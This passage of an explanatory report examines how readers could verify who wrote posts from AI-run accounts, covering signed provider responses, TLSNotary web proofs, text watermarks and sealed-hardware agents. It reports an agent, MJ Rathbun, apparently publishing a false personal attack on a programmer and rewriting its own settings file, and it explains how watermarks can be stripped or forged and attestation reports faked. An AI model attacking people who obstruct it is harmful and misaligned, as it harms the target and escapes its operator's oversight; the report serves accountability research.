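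The missing logs would probably have settled this. The operator's messages from the first eight hours would show whether the operator had given an order, and dated copies of the personality file would show who had added what. Shambaugh asked for the file's history before the operator appeared, and he asked anyone claiming to own the agent to post a unique code from one of its accounts. Posting the code would prove that the person currently controlled the account, but not what the owner had told the agent earlier.

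Shambaugh bases his odds on this evidence, putting them at 75% autonomous, 20% directed and 5% human. The 5% looks about right, or even too high, given the 59 hours. He supports it by citing Li's study as showing that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. But Li's figure, 54.8%, is the share of classified accounts that had irregular timing. Those accounts make up about 10% of all accounts in the data, and irregular timing is not the same as posing as a bot.

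The ratio between the other two figures, nearly four to one, is less well supported. Most of the record (the hours, the speed, the AI style and the apostrophes) fits both explanations equally well, so it doesn't change the odds between them. The case for autonomy rests on the operator's denial, the agent's comments that corrective guidance came only afterwards, and some reasoning about motive. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll, and no one had much reason to expect the post to go viral. The anonymity, the six days and how easily an order could have stayed hidden count against it. Autonomy still seems more likely, but 60% would also be a reasonable estimate of its probability.

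### Does the degree of autonomy matter?

Shambaugh thinks people care too much about whether the operator ordered the attack, though he grants that the precise degree of autonomy interests safety researchers. If the operator did order it, anyone can now have software research a stranger and publish a personal attack at almost no cost, with little risk of being traced. If the agent did it unprompted, software is attacking people who get in its way. "Both are possible, neither is good news," he writes. He adds that if an agent can drift into this behaviour by accident, somebody else can easily produce it on purpose.

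This is hard to dispute as a description of the victim's position. In either case, the post was equally false and equally easy for an employer to find, and Shambaugh had to spend the same hours answering it.

The right response depends heavily on whether a malicious operator or the agent itself was responsible. If it was an operator, the remedy is to identify and deter that person. If the agent attacks people because of a few boastful lines in a settings file, the product is faulty, and a great many other agents run on the same software with files no more extreme than this one. Deterring malicious operators would do nothing about those agents, whose owners mean no harm and may not be watching. The likely number of future victims depends on how many people want to harass someone in the first case, and on how many agents are running in the second.

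Blame also depends on whether the model or a person was behind the posts. Ordering a false attack on someone is much worse than failing to supervise a program, so an operator who did the first has a strong reason to confess to the second. If the public agrees that the difference hardly matters, that confession does the operator even less harm. In a confused GitHub comment, the agent wrote that a boss who corrects an employee only afterward "bears less responsibility" than one who urges restraint beforehand. Most people would say the reverse, at least if the boss had been warned of the risk.

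Shambaugh's own proposals come close to resolving the disagreement. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable. If operators were liable for whatever their agents published, a victim would not need to prove who chose the words. But US defamation law generally requires proof of fault, so a victim who sued today would have to show what the operator knew or carelessly ignored, and the private messages from those first eight hours could decide the case.

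## Can the provider sign or mark what its model writes?

Apart from the operator, usually only the provider sees both the request sent to a model and the text that comes back. The provider could help readers by signing each response, which would give the operator a code to publish alongside the post. It could also mark the text itself, by steering small choices of wording into a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. By December 2026 the largest providers were marking a lot of text, but none appeared to sign it in a form that outsiders could check.

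### How a signed response works

Suppose an AI account's program asks a provider's model for a post. The request contains the model's name, the system prompt and the messages. The provider runs the model, computes one hash of the request and another of the response, and signs a statement containing both hashes. The operator publishes the post along with the request, the complete response and the signed statement. A reader hashes the request and the response, checks that the results match the statement, and checks the signature with the provider's public key. The reader then compares the post with the text in the response to detect any edits made before posting.

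*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add such statements to the programming interfaces that providers already sell. The customer's program includes an "attestation" field in its request, and the service returns the signed statement in a field of the same name. The program can also mark the statement as required, in which case a service that cannot sign should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

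Software may reorder the fields of a request or write 1 as 1.0 without changing its meaning, so AEX converts everything to a standard form before hashing. Intermediaries between the customer and the model may also add harmless fields, such as a tracking number. AEX therefore lets the customer choose whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, the hash also records which of the chosen fields were absent, so nobody can add one unnoticed.

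Letting customers choose what the hash covers suits those who distrust intermediaries. But with an AI account, the customer is the operator, whom the reader has doubts about. An operator could have the hash cover the model's name and temperature but not the messages, and would still get a valid signature, though it would be no evidence of what the model was told to write. To rule this out, readers need a hash of the whole request.

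Models usually send their text in small pieces as they generate it. AEX links the pieces in a chain of hashes. In simplified form, with H as the hash function,

*c*₀ = H(request), *c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁, H(*i*, pieceᵢ)).

The provider signs the final link, which depends on all the pieces and their order. It can also sign checkpoints along the way, so that a customer whose connection fails can still confirm the part that arrived. Suppose a model writes, "I want to be free. That, at least, is what a robot in a film would say." An operator who publishes only the first sentence might have a valid checkpoint for it, but could not produce a final signature for that sentence alone, so a reader would know that the text was incomplete.

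Some services have good reasons to alter a model's output, for example to remove personal data. In AEX, each approved intermediary signs a receipt that links the hash of the text it received to the hash of the text it passed on. A reader can follow these receipts back to the original without seeing the earlier versions. The receipts show who changed the text, but not whether they changed one comma or the entire post. AEX doesn't allow checkpoints on altered output, because a checkpoint authenticates only the original.

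Guan tested the design on one computer with a simulated provider. In 100 timed runs, every response passed the check, which took a median of between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds depending on the set-up. Real networks would add delays, but the cryptography is fast enough for any chatbot.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid AEX signature shows that a particular issuer tied a particular request to a particular output. Guan says it doesn't prove which weights the provider used, or that the provider added no hidden prompt or private search results. The model's name in a signed response is therefore the provider's unverified claim. A provider that quietly switched to a smaller model at busy times could sign those responses in the same way, although a customer who found out would have signed evidence of the false statement.

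The value of a provider's signature depends on who runs the account. A company like Anthropic has little reason to lie for a stranger whose agent uses Claude, so its signature would be good evidence that the stranger hadn't tampered with the post. xAI both provides Grok and runs its account, so it would be vouching for itself if it signed a Grok post.

Even an honest provider can sign a post that the operator dictated, because the model did output the text. The signature helps against dictation only if it also covers the request and someone can read that request.

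Reading the request doesn't always show whether a person supplied the content of a post, either. An agent's context often includes notes from earlier sessions, and an operator can open the notes file and type, "I have decided to ask the company not to retire me." The signed request would include that line but wouldn't show who wrote it. To rule out a person, the agent would need a signed response from the session in which the model supposedly wrote the note, and then signed responses for whatever influenced that session. An operator can also influence what gets posted by requesting 50 drafts, each with a valid signature, and choosing which one to publish.

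### What it costs to reveal the request

A full request can contain the operator's system prompt, private messages from users and pages of notes about those users. Publishing the full request would make the post much easier to check, but it would expose people who never agreed to it.

The operator can instead publish the signed statement and keep the request private. The hash in the statement commits the operator to that request, so it can't later give an auditor or a court a more innocent one. The public learns only that some fixed request exists.

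A hash can also leak information when the request is short and predictable, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. AEX lets the customer add a random number to the request before hashing, which prevents this as long as the number stays secret. Guan recommends this step but doesn't require it.

If the provider hashes the whole request at once, the operator must reveal all of it or none of it. A provider could instead hash each message separately and sign a hash of the list of hashes. The operator could then reveal the system prompt and withhold a user's message about an illness. But the withheld message could also be an instruction to write the post, so readers would still need somebody they trust to look at it.

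### Does any provider sign its text?

Some providers already sign part of what their models write, but outsiders can't check the signatures. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to oversee models in use, reports that Anthropic and Google sign the blocks of reasoning that their models produce before an answer. A customer's program sends these blocks back with its next request, and the provider checks the signature to make sure nobody has altered them. Ansari notes that letting third parties verify such evidence would take further specification.

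Providers are much further ahead with files than with text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude attaches a signed label to supported files such as images, and anyone can check it with a free tool. The label follows C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from. OpenAI has a public page that checks images and audio for similar signals. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for marking AI content also covers text, and Slaughter and May says its marks include digitally signed metadata. But a post on a social network is usually plain text, with nowhere to attach a label that would survive copying.

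An operator could post a picture of the text instead, with a signed label from Claude. The label would show that Claude had made or processed the picture, but a person could have supplied the words. The label would also disappear if the website re-saved the file or a reader took a screenshot.

Providers may leave their text unsigned because they see little demand for signatures. They may also be reluctant to sign a promise about which model gave each answer, since a customer could later use it against them. The cryptography is cheap, so cost can't be what stops them.

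### Web proofs

Without the provider's help, a web proof can show what the provider's server sent. An ordinary secure connection leaves no such proof. A program that connects to a website over TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, can confirm that it has reached the right server. But the program and the server then share the same secret keys, so the program's owner could later use them to fabricate a convincing record of the conversation.

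TLSNotary, the best-known tool for web proofs, prevents this by bringing in another party, the notary:

1. The operator's program and the notary connect to the provider together, each holding only part of the secret keys.
2. They encrypt the request and decrypt the reply by multi-party computation, a method that lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The notary never sees the readable text.
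3. The notary signs a commitment to the record of the conversation.
4. The operator reveals chosen parts of the record, and a reader checks them against the notary's signature.

The idea came from Bitcoin traders who wanted to prove that a bank payment had gone through. They asked why a buyer couldn't take a "cryptographic screenshot" of the bank's website, and an early version followed in June 2014 (TLSNotary, 2025).

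*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies TLSNotary to AI agents so that readers can check an agent's output without trusting whoever runs it. The paper names Truth Terminal among the agents whose readers have to trust the operator. A short exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds without a notary and about 2.5 seconds with one. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the notarised time had risen to 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Even that delay hardly matters for an account that posts every few hours.

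The limit on data size is more serious. The researchers' own notary handled up to 64 kilobytes (roughly 10,000 words) in each direction per session, and the public notary accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data. An agent that reads several web pages before it posts could easily exceed both limits.

Grigor and colleagues also have the operator publish an "Agent Identity Document" to compare the proof with. It names the model, the provider's address, the notary's key and the rules for building a request, and its hash serves as the agent's identity. A reader checks that the server's reply is genuine and that the request followed the published rules, which comes close to checking the disclosed configuration. The researchers built a trading agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that supplied this evidence with every decision, taking an average of 5.8 seconds each time.

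The notary has to be independent, because an operator who secretly controls it or steals its signing key can fabricate any reply. The proof shows only what the server at the other end sent. In the tests, the researchers reached GPT-4o through another company, RedPill, so those proofs cover RedPill's server, not OpenAI's. The operator can also black out parts of the record. They need to do this to hide the secret key to their provider account, but they could hide an instruction the same way.

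Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can still choose which outputs to show, or present an old proof as new. TLSNotary is also unfinished. PSE, which develops it, planned a production-ready version for the second half of 2026, according to a roadmap from the first half of that year. Work on TLS 1.3, the newest version of the encryption protocol, was on hold, which would be a problem if a provider stopped accepting older versions.

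### Shared conversation pages

Most people who want to prove what a chatbot wrote use a simpler method, a shared link. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users publish a conversation as a page on the provider's own website. The link is far better evidence than a screenshot because readers see the text at the provider's address, whereas anyone can change the words on a page in their browser before taking a screenshot.

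The page is still weaker than a web proof. The user can usually delete it, and a reader who saved a copy then has no signature to show anyone else. It may also leave out part of the context, such as the user's saved instructions. Someone could save the instruction "when I ask how you are, reply that you are afraid of being retired", ask the question in a new conversation, and share a page that shows only the question and the answer. The page doesn't show how many conversations the user tried before sharing that one. Most automated accounts use a provider's programming interface, which generally doesn't offer such pages.

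### How a watermark gets into the words

A watermark is a pattern in the model's choice of words, so it stays with the text when someone copies it. A model often picks at random between words that both fit, such as "overcast" and "grey". With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick instead. The result looks equally random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the pattern more often than they would by chance.

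Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed this approach in 2022. In 2024, Google DeepMind published a version called SynthID-Text, which picks each token by a small tournament. In a one-round version, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine whether each possible token gets a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. Averaged over all possible assignments, each token wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it without the tournament.

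If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, since it has a 0 only when both do. If both draws give the same token, the winner has a 1 only half the time. So if the draws agree with probability *a*, the expected share of 1s in the text is

*a*/2 + 3(1 − *a*)/4 = (3 − *a*)/4.

Unmarked text has a share of one half. To test a text of *n* tokens, the provider recalculates each token's number, counts the 1s (*k*) and computes

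*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2),

which is how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would give. The table assumes that the draws agree 60% of the time, so that 60% of tokens in marked text have a 1. The last column gives the chance of detecting the mark if the provider accepts false alarms on at most 1% of unmarked texts.

| Length | 1s expected by chance | 1s expected with the mark | Typical *z* | Chance of detection |
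|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens (about 45 words) | 30 | 36 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | 69% |
| 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) | 500 | 600 | 6.3 | Over 99% |

An ordinary post on X is about as long as the text in the first row. Real systems run more rounds and get more evidence from each token, but the score still grows only with the square root of the length. A provider could pool 20 short posts and get a clear result for the account. This would show that the model usually writes the posts, but not that it wrote a particular one, as with counting a detector's verdicts.

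Adobe describes an older design, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It divides the possible tokens into a green list and a red list at each step and raises the scores of the green ones. The provider then counts green tokens in much the same way, but this method does change how likely the model is to use each word.

No watermark works where the model has no real choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a title beginning "Principia…", which only "Mathematica" can complete. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than essays.

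The same is true of exact dictation. A model that repeats an operator's sentence has almost no choice at any step, so *a* is close to 1 and the share of 1s falls to one half. A dictated 300-word statement would get a valid signature but would probably show no watermark. In this respect a watermark is closer to what readers mean by authorship, because it reflects the model's choices. But the text still carries the full watermark if the operator orders a "heartfelt apology" and leaves the wording to the model, or picks one draft from 50.

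### Which posts carry a watermark?

Google already uses SynthID on most of its generated text, according to Information Age. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID in Claude, and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark by region. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI has its own method, textGrain, which OpenAI says "matched or exceeded" others such as SynthID.

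These marking systems exist largely because of the EU's AI Act. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) says that new AI systems had to mark their output from August 2, 2026, and that those already on the EU market had until December 2.

The mark is especially easy to lose on AI accounts. OpenAI announced that it would mark ChatGPT text in the EU, but customers of its programming interface have to opt in, so an operator who uses the interface decides whether posts carry the mark. Anthropic warns that on six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings. An operator who runs an open model, as Ayrey did for Truth Terminal, controls the sampling software and can leave the mark out.

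The published accuracy is moderate even for longer posts. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test detects about 80% of marked 200-token passages, with a target of flagging no more than 1% of unmarked ones. At those rates, a positive result multiplies the odds that the model was involved by about 80, while a negative result multiplies the odds that it wasn't by only about five. If a person had written 10 of an account's 1,000 such posts, the test would find no mark in about 208, and fewer than 5% of those would be the person's.

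The EU's marking rules make an exception for very short text, according to Information Age. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a co-chair of the group that drafted the EU code put the threshold at 200 tokens. Most posts on X are much shorter than that, so providers may not have to mark the typical post at all.

Few readers could run the test, because only the provider that holds the key can check for its own mark. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that nobody can independently confirm the result. Anthropic offers its detector to approved groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses. OpenAI is also starting with researchers, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI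 Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools.

### What a positive result means

Anthropic says that finding its watermark means Claude was probably involved at some point, and that the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The mark contains nothing about the customer, the account or the conversation. If a publicist drafted a post in an ordinary Claude chat and pasted it into an agent's account, the post would therefore be marked even though the agent didn't write it.

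A person can also change the meaning of a marked text while keeping most of the mark. Inserting "not" into a 300-word statement reverses a claim but affects only a few of the choices the test examines. Heavier editing can remove the mark. When someone changes a quarter of the words, OpenAI's detection rate falls from about 80% to 17%.

Researchers have also forged watermarks without the key. They collected many marked texts from a model and learned enough of the pattern to produce new text that passed the test. These attacks mostly targeted designs whose details were public, and it isn't publicly known how well they would work on the current versions from Anthropic and OpenAI. The operator of an AI account mostly doesn't need forgery, though, because they can ask the real model to write the post.

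### Who runs the account and who wrote the post

Other systems identify the person or company behind an agent. Meta bought Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, in March 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who praised its "always-on directory" for connecting agents. *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots* (Noles, 2026) adds that Meta saw it as a way for agents to verify their identities and "stay tethered to human owners".

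A reliable registry of that kind would have let Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked, find out at once who ran the agent, though not whether that person had ordered the attack. Moltbook's early security failure shows how much a registry depends on protecting its keys.

Agents can also sign their web traffic. Under HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard that Guan cites as a close relative of AEX, a program signs chosen parts of each request it sends to a website. If the agent's maker has published the matching public key, the website can confirm that the request came from someone who holds the secret key. This helps the website distinguish a known company's agent from an impostor. But the signature covers a request to publish text, and it would be equally valid if a person had typed the text.

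Grigor and colleagues also criticize several industry schemes that give agents credentials, including Google's Agent2Agent, for assuming that whoever runs the agent is honest. To check authorship, a reader needs evidence of what the agent did as well as who was running it.

Identity checks could still distinguish xAI's own statements from Grok's replies if the company signed them with different keys. But Grok's key would be useful only if no employee could sign with it, and ensuring that requires sealed hardware.

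## Can sealed hardware keep people out of the account?

To sign its chatbot's replies with a key that no employee can use, a company could keep the key in a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The environment can also hold an account's password. If a program inside it creates the password, logs in and publishes the posts, no person needs to know the password. In autumn 2024, a small team set up an account on X this way.

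Phones use sealed hardware to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent it as "confidential computing". Current server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, seal a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. They encrypt its memory so that the real computer's operating system cannot read it.

### How remote attestation works

Readers can't see which program is running in the sealed environment, and the operator could have put anything there. Remote attestation lets them check from a distance. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure for agents that chat with strangers. For an AI account, it would work like this:

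1. The operator publishes the code of the program that runs the account, then loads the program into the sealed environment.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program produces a post and hashes the post together with the input that led to it.
4. The hardware puts both hashes in a report and signs it with a key that the operator cannot reach. The chip's maker, or the cloud company that owns the machine, has certified this key.
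5. A reader computes the measurement from the published code and compares it with the one in the report. The reader also hashes the input and the post, and checks the signature against the maker's certificate.

The measurement would not match the published code if the operator had secretly added a line that let a person type posts. Somebody still has to read the published code, because the measurement would match if that code openly contained such a line.

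Jin and colleagues wanted to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a safety filter. They ran OpenClaw agents in sealed environments on Amazon's cloud, then simulated cheating by changing the filter's code, the signed report or the agent's reply. The checks caught all 210 attempts. Replies took 25 to 38% longer to generate than on an ordinary machine, and each report added about a tenth of a second. The sealed machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, which a company could easily afford but a hobbyist might not. An ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month.

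This design would not stop an operator from dictating posts. To keep the operator's agent private, the hardware measures only the filter and the code around it, before the agent and its system prompt load. An operator could put the text of a post in the prompt, and the report would still pass. An AI account would need a program that includes the prompt in the measurement or puts its hash in every report, and that also records later changes. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, could rewrite its own personality file, so a measurement taken at launch might soon have been out of date.

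### An account whose password nobody knew

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how the AI company built the X account @tee_hee_he with members of Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain. They were responding to accounts like Truth Terminal, whose operator had the login details and could post or delete anything. They pointed out that promising to forget a password is useless because nobody can check it. Ecosyste.ms (2024), an index of open-source software, dates the project's code to October 29, 2024.

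The team first gave the sealed program the log-in details of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that doesn't require a recovery option. The program confirmed that the account had none, then changed the email password to one it had generated itself. It then used an automated browser to log in to X, change the password there too, and replace the X account's email address with the one it now controlled.

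It then removed the other ways a person could regain access. It deleted any linked phone number, which someone could have used to reset the password. It disconnected any apps that already had permission to post and logged out every open session. It then obtained an access token, which let it post through X's programming interface every 30 minutes.

Immediately after changing the password, the program requested a signed report containing the account's name. The published code could produce such a report only after taking over the account, so anyone who had checked the code could conclude that the sealed program had sole control. The report also contained a hash of the whole virtual machine and showed whether the computer's firmware was up to date. The virtual machine had no administrator log-in, so the team could stop it but not change it.

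The team also set the program to print the log-in details in a debug log seven days after launch, so that they could take the account back or pass it to another AI. The protection therefore lasted a week at most, but the signature on the report doesn't expire. A reader who found the report a month later could verify it and wrongly conclude that nobody had the password. The program could have avoided this by publishing a new dated report every hour until it released the log-in details.

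Neither Nous Research nor Flashbots seems to have published an account of what happened after the seventh day. Their description of the experiment links to the code and the measurement, but it has "TODO" where it should give the locations of the signed report, the packaged program and the virtual machine's image. The experiment is good evidence that a program can take over an X account, but there is little public evidence of how well the arrangement held up.

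### What the seal covered

The table applies the five claims to @tee_hee_he during its first week, assuming that the hardware worked as intended.

| Claim | What the sealed program established | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| A language model wrote the text | The published code posted what a model service returned | The service was outside the sealed environment |
| It was the named model | The code requested a particular model | The service could have used another |
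| Disclosed configuration | The team could not change the code or settings after launch | The service could have added hidden instructions |
| Nobody dictated, edited or selected | The team could not edit posts | People could influence posts through the prompt and messages |
| Only the program could post | The team did not have the password or access token | X and the email provider could still get in |

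Sealed hardware strengthened the claim about access more than any other claim. In every earlier example, somebody had the password and readers had to trust that person. With @tee_hee_he, they had to trust Intel's hardware, X and Cock.li instead. X can post from any account or reset its password. Staff at Cock.li could have requested a password reset and read the email that X sent. Intel, X and Cock.li had no obvious reason to interfere, whereas an operator often does. Grok would be a harder case, because the company that runs it also owns X.

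Nous Research mentions a way to avoid relying on the platform. The program can create a signing key inside the sealed environment and sign every post with it, and readers can ignore any post without a valid signature. X could still publish something under the account's name, but could not sign it. A common type of signature is 86 characters long, nearly a third of an ordinary post on X, so the program would probably publish its signatures on a separate page.

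A bigger gap is that the model runs outside the sealed hardware. The sealed program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a company that passes them on to model providers, and the team acknowledged that they were trusting it to run the right model. Jin and colleagues also used an outside model, GPT-5.1. They suggest that the measured code should connect only to a server with the expected security certificate. This shows that the request went to the right company, but not what the company did with it. A signature from the provider on each response would add some evidence.

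The operator of a sealed account can still choose what it talks about. The operator writes the prompt before launch and can send the account public messages afterwards under another name. An operator could also launch 50 sealed agents, each with its own account, and promote only the most entertaining one. Every post on that account would come from the model, but the selection effect would be similar to choosing the best of 50 drafts.

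### Sealed agents in public

Spore.fun tried the idea on a larger scale. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a company that rents out sealed computing, launched it in December 2024 as a survival contest for AI agents. Each agent issued a cryptocurrency token, created its own X log-in inside sealed hardware, and used money from the token to pay for computing. An agent whose token reached a value of $500,000 could create new agents. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, collected 17,214 posts, including 16,268 replies, that the first agent made between January and April 2025.

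Strangers could influence the agent's posts by replying to it, because it stored every mention and reply it received and its memory influenced what it wrote later. According to the developers, trolls repeated an insult so many times that the agent began using it. Nobody had broken into the hardware or changed the program, and a signed report would have passed every check.

Two of the first agent's offspring, Adam and Eve, began with identical code. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their own offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and to chance in the model's output. A reader who wanted to know why Adam objected would therefore need its memory as well as its code.

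The developers could also intervene in the experiment despite the seal. They rewrote the launch procedure after automated traders ruined the first generation, and they had a kill switch that could end any agent. Although the published rule was that only AI could create AI, people changed the program between generations.

Descriptions of these agents often leave out the control that people keep over them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun as an example of agents that run "with no human able to reach in and stop them", but Hu and Rong report a kill switch. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as independently managing its Twitter account, although Ayrey had the log-ins and filtered its posts.

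The same study includes interviews with 13 people who had worked on such agents. One developer said that nobody on the team could get into their agent's email or Twitter account. The developer added that updates to the agent went through a key management system, which one person, several people together or a vote of token holders could control. If one person controls updates, that person can install a new version that posts whatever they type. The measurement would change, but only readers who checked a new report would notice.

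A control panel can also let people post to an account whose password is sealed. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that an intruder got into the dashboard of a popular AI account and queued two replies, which caused the loss of 55 ether. The intruder didn't need to trick the model or steal the account's password. An operator could use a similar dashboard to publish their own words.

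Companies were still offering agents that run inside sealed hardware in 2026. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises one that works as a journalist and accepts anonymous tips. Readers would still have to trust the hardware's maker and whoever can update the agent, despite the page's claim of "Zero trust required".

### Sealing the model too

The gap about the model closes if the model also runs in sealed hardware. Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which do the necessary arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia has sold GPUs with confidential computing since the H100, which began shipping in 2023. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes *Omega*, a system that combines such a GPU with a sealed ordinary processor. Omega's signed report covers the GPU, the agent's code, the model, the user's input, the result and a random number from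 the user, which prevents anyone from presenting an old report as new.

A report like this would be strong evidence for the claim about the named model. The provider could keep the weights private, because a hash is enough to show that today's post and last month's came from the same weights. But readers with only the hash would still rely on the provider to tell them which model those weights belong to.

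Sealing slows data transfers to the GPU. An ordinary GPU can't read sealed memory, so the processor first has to copy the data to an unprotected area. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement on Intel's TDX in which such transfers ran at 50 to 75% of normal speed.

This affects transfers, not the calculations on the GPU, so it should matter little for short posts. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues measured 15 gigabytes per second between shared memory and the GPU, so loading the model takes about a second, and the weights can then stay on the GPU. A prompt of several thousand words is only tens of kilobytes. Delays grow when the model's working data for a long context no longer fits on the GPU, because the processor may have to resend some of it for every new token.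 This estimate leaves out any slowdown from encryption on a confidential GPU.

### A small verifier and an untrusted GPU

Confidential GPUs are still less widely available than ordinary ones, but Chen and colleagues' system, VeriAttn, works with any GPU and doesn't require trusting it. The GPU does most of the computation, and a program in a sealed CPU checks the results. This is possible because checking a large multiplication can take far less work than doing it.

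Suppose the GPU claims that two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, multiply to give *C*. The sealed program picks a secret list of random numbers, *w*, and compares

*A*(*Bw*) with *Cw*.

If *C* is correct, the two sides are equal. If it is wrong, they will almost certainly differ, because the GPU has no access to *w* and so can't produce errors tailored to cancel out. For one such step on a 6,000-token prompt, with a typical table width of 128, computing *C* takes about 4.6 billion multiplications and checking it takes about 37 million.

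GPUs round their results, so even one doing the correct computation will give slightly different answers. VeriAttn therefore accepts differences below a small tolerance. The chance of missing an error depends on its size. If the largest error in any row is 100 times the tolerance, one check misses it at most 0.8% of the time, and two independent checks both miss it at most 0.006% of the time.

Language models also calculate many exponentials when deciding how much attention to give each earlier token. For a score *s*, the GPU has to return *y* = exp(*s*). VeriAttn picks a secret whole number *a* for each score and checks that

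log(*y*₁^*a*₁ × *y*₂^*a*₂ × …) = *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + …

For scores of 1 and 2 with secret numbers 3 and 2, both sides equal 7. The sealed program can check a whole row this way with one logarithm instead of thousands of exponentials. Earlier systems calculated the exponentials in the sealed processor, so they had to send large tables back and forth.

Chen and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. The table shows how many times faster VeriAttn was than two other designs that use sealed processors.

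| Alternative | Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | Time per token, 10,000-token output |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier split between a sealed processor and a GPU | 2.6 to 3.4 times faster | 3.9 to 5.4 times faster |
| Everything in the sealed processor | 3.1 to 5.2 times faster | 2.2 to 3.2 times faster |

VeriAttn was also roughly 100 times faster than zkLLM, which uses zero-knowledge proofs and so doesn't depend on sealed hardware. An unchecked GPU would be faster still, but some delay is acceptable for an account that posts every half hour. The main limit is scale, since the best commercial models are probably much larger than the ones tested. VeriAttn's check is also reliable only if nobody can break into the sealed processor, because anyone who learned the secret numbers could make the GPU return wrong results that pass.

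### What the owner of the machine can do

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in sealed hardware. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated some of SEV-SNP's protections using software alone. It also lists a flaw Google found in February 2025 that let someone load malicious low-level code on AMD processors. Signed reports help with known flaws because they can show whether a machine has the latest updates.

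The attacks published in autumn 2025 are harder to deal with. Two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. In October, a third, TEE.fail, worked on servers with the newer DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built to observe the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The encryption always turns the same data into the same scrambled form, and the resulting patterns revealed secret keys.

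The team extracted the keys that Intel's hardware uses to sign reports from machines that Intel's checks classed as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for any program, including one that never ran in sealed hardware. The team also extracted secret keys from AMD's sealed environment. Nvidia's protection failed too when it relied on the compromised Intel reports. The team ran AI software with no protection and passed the check by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer.

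The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put a comparable set-up at about $170,000. A stranger on the internet can't carry out the attack, and a technician in a guarded data centre would take a considerable risk. But an operator who owns the machine already has the access and control, and can work undisturbed.

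Such an operator could type a post by hand and attach a forged report that the published program had produced it. The measurement, the hash of the post and the signature would all be correct, so neither the public nor an auditor who relied on the report could detect the forgery. The researchers showed that this kind of forgery worked against dstack, the software framework that @tee_hee_he ran on. There is no sign that anyone attacked the @tee_hee_he experiment, which took place a year earlier. But if the people who ran it repeated it today on their own machine, the report would not convince anyone who already distrusted them.

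Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products, and SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. The companies' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre and wants protection from other software on it, but it doesn't help with an AI account, where the person to keep out may own the server. Some descriptions still promise more protection than the manufacturers do. *AI Identity* (2026), for example, says that sealed hardware protects code from "even the hardware owner".

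### Who should own the machine?

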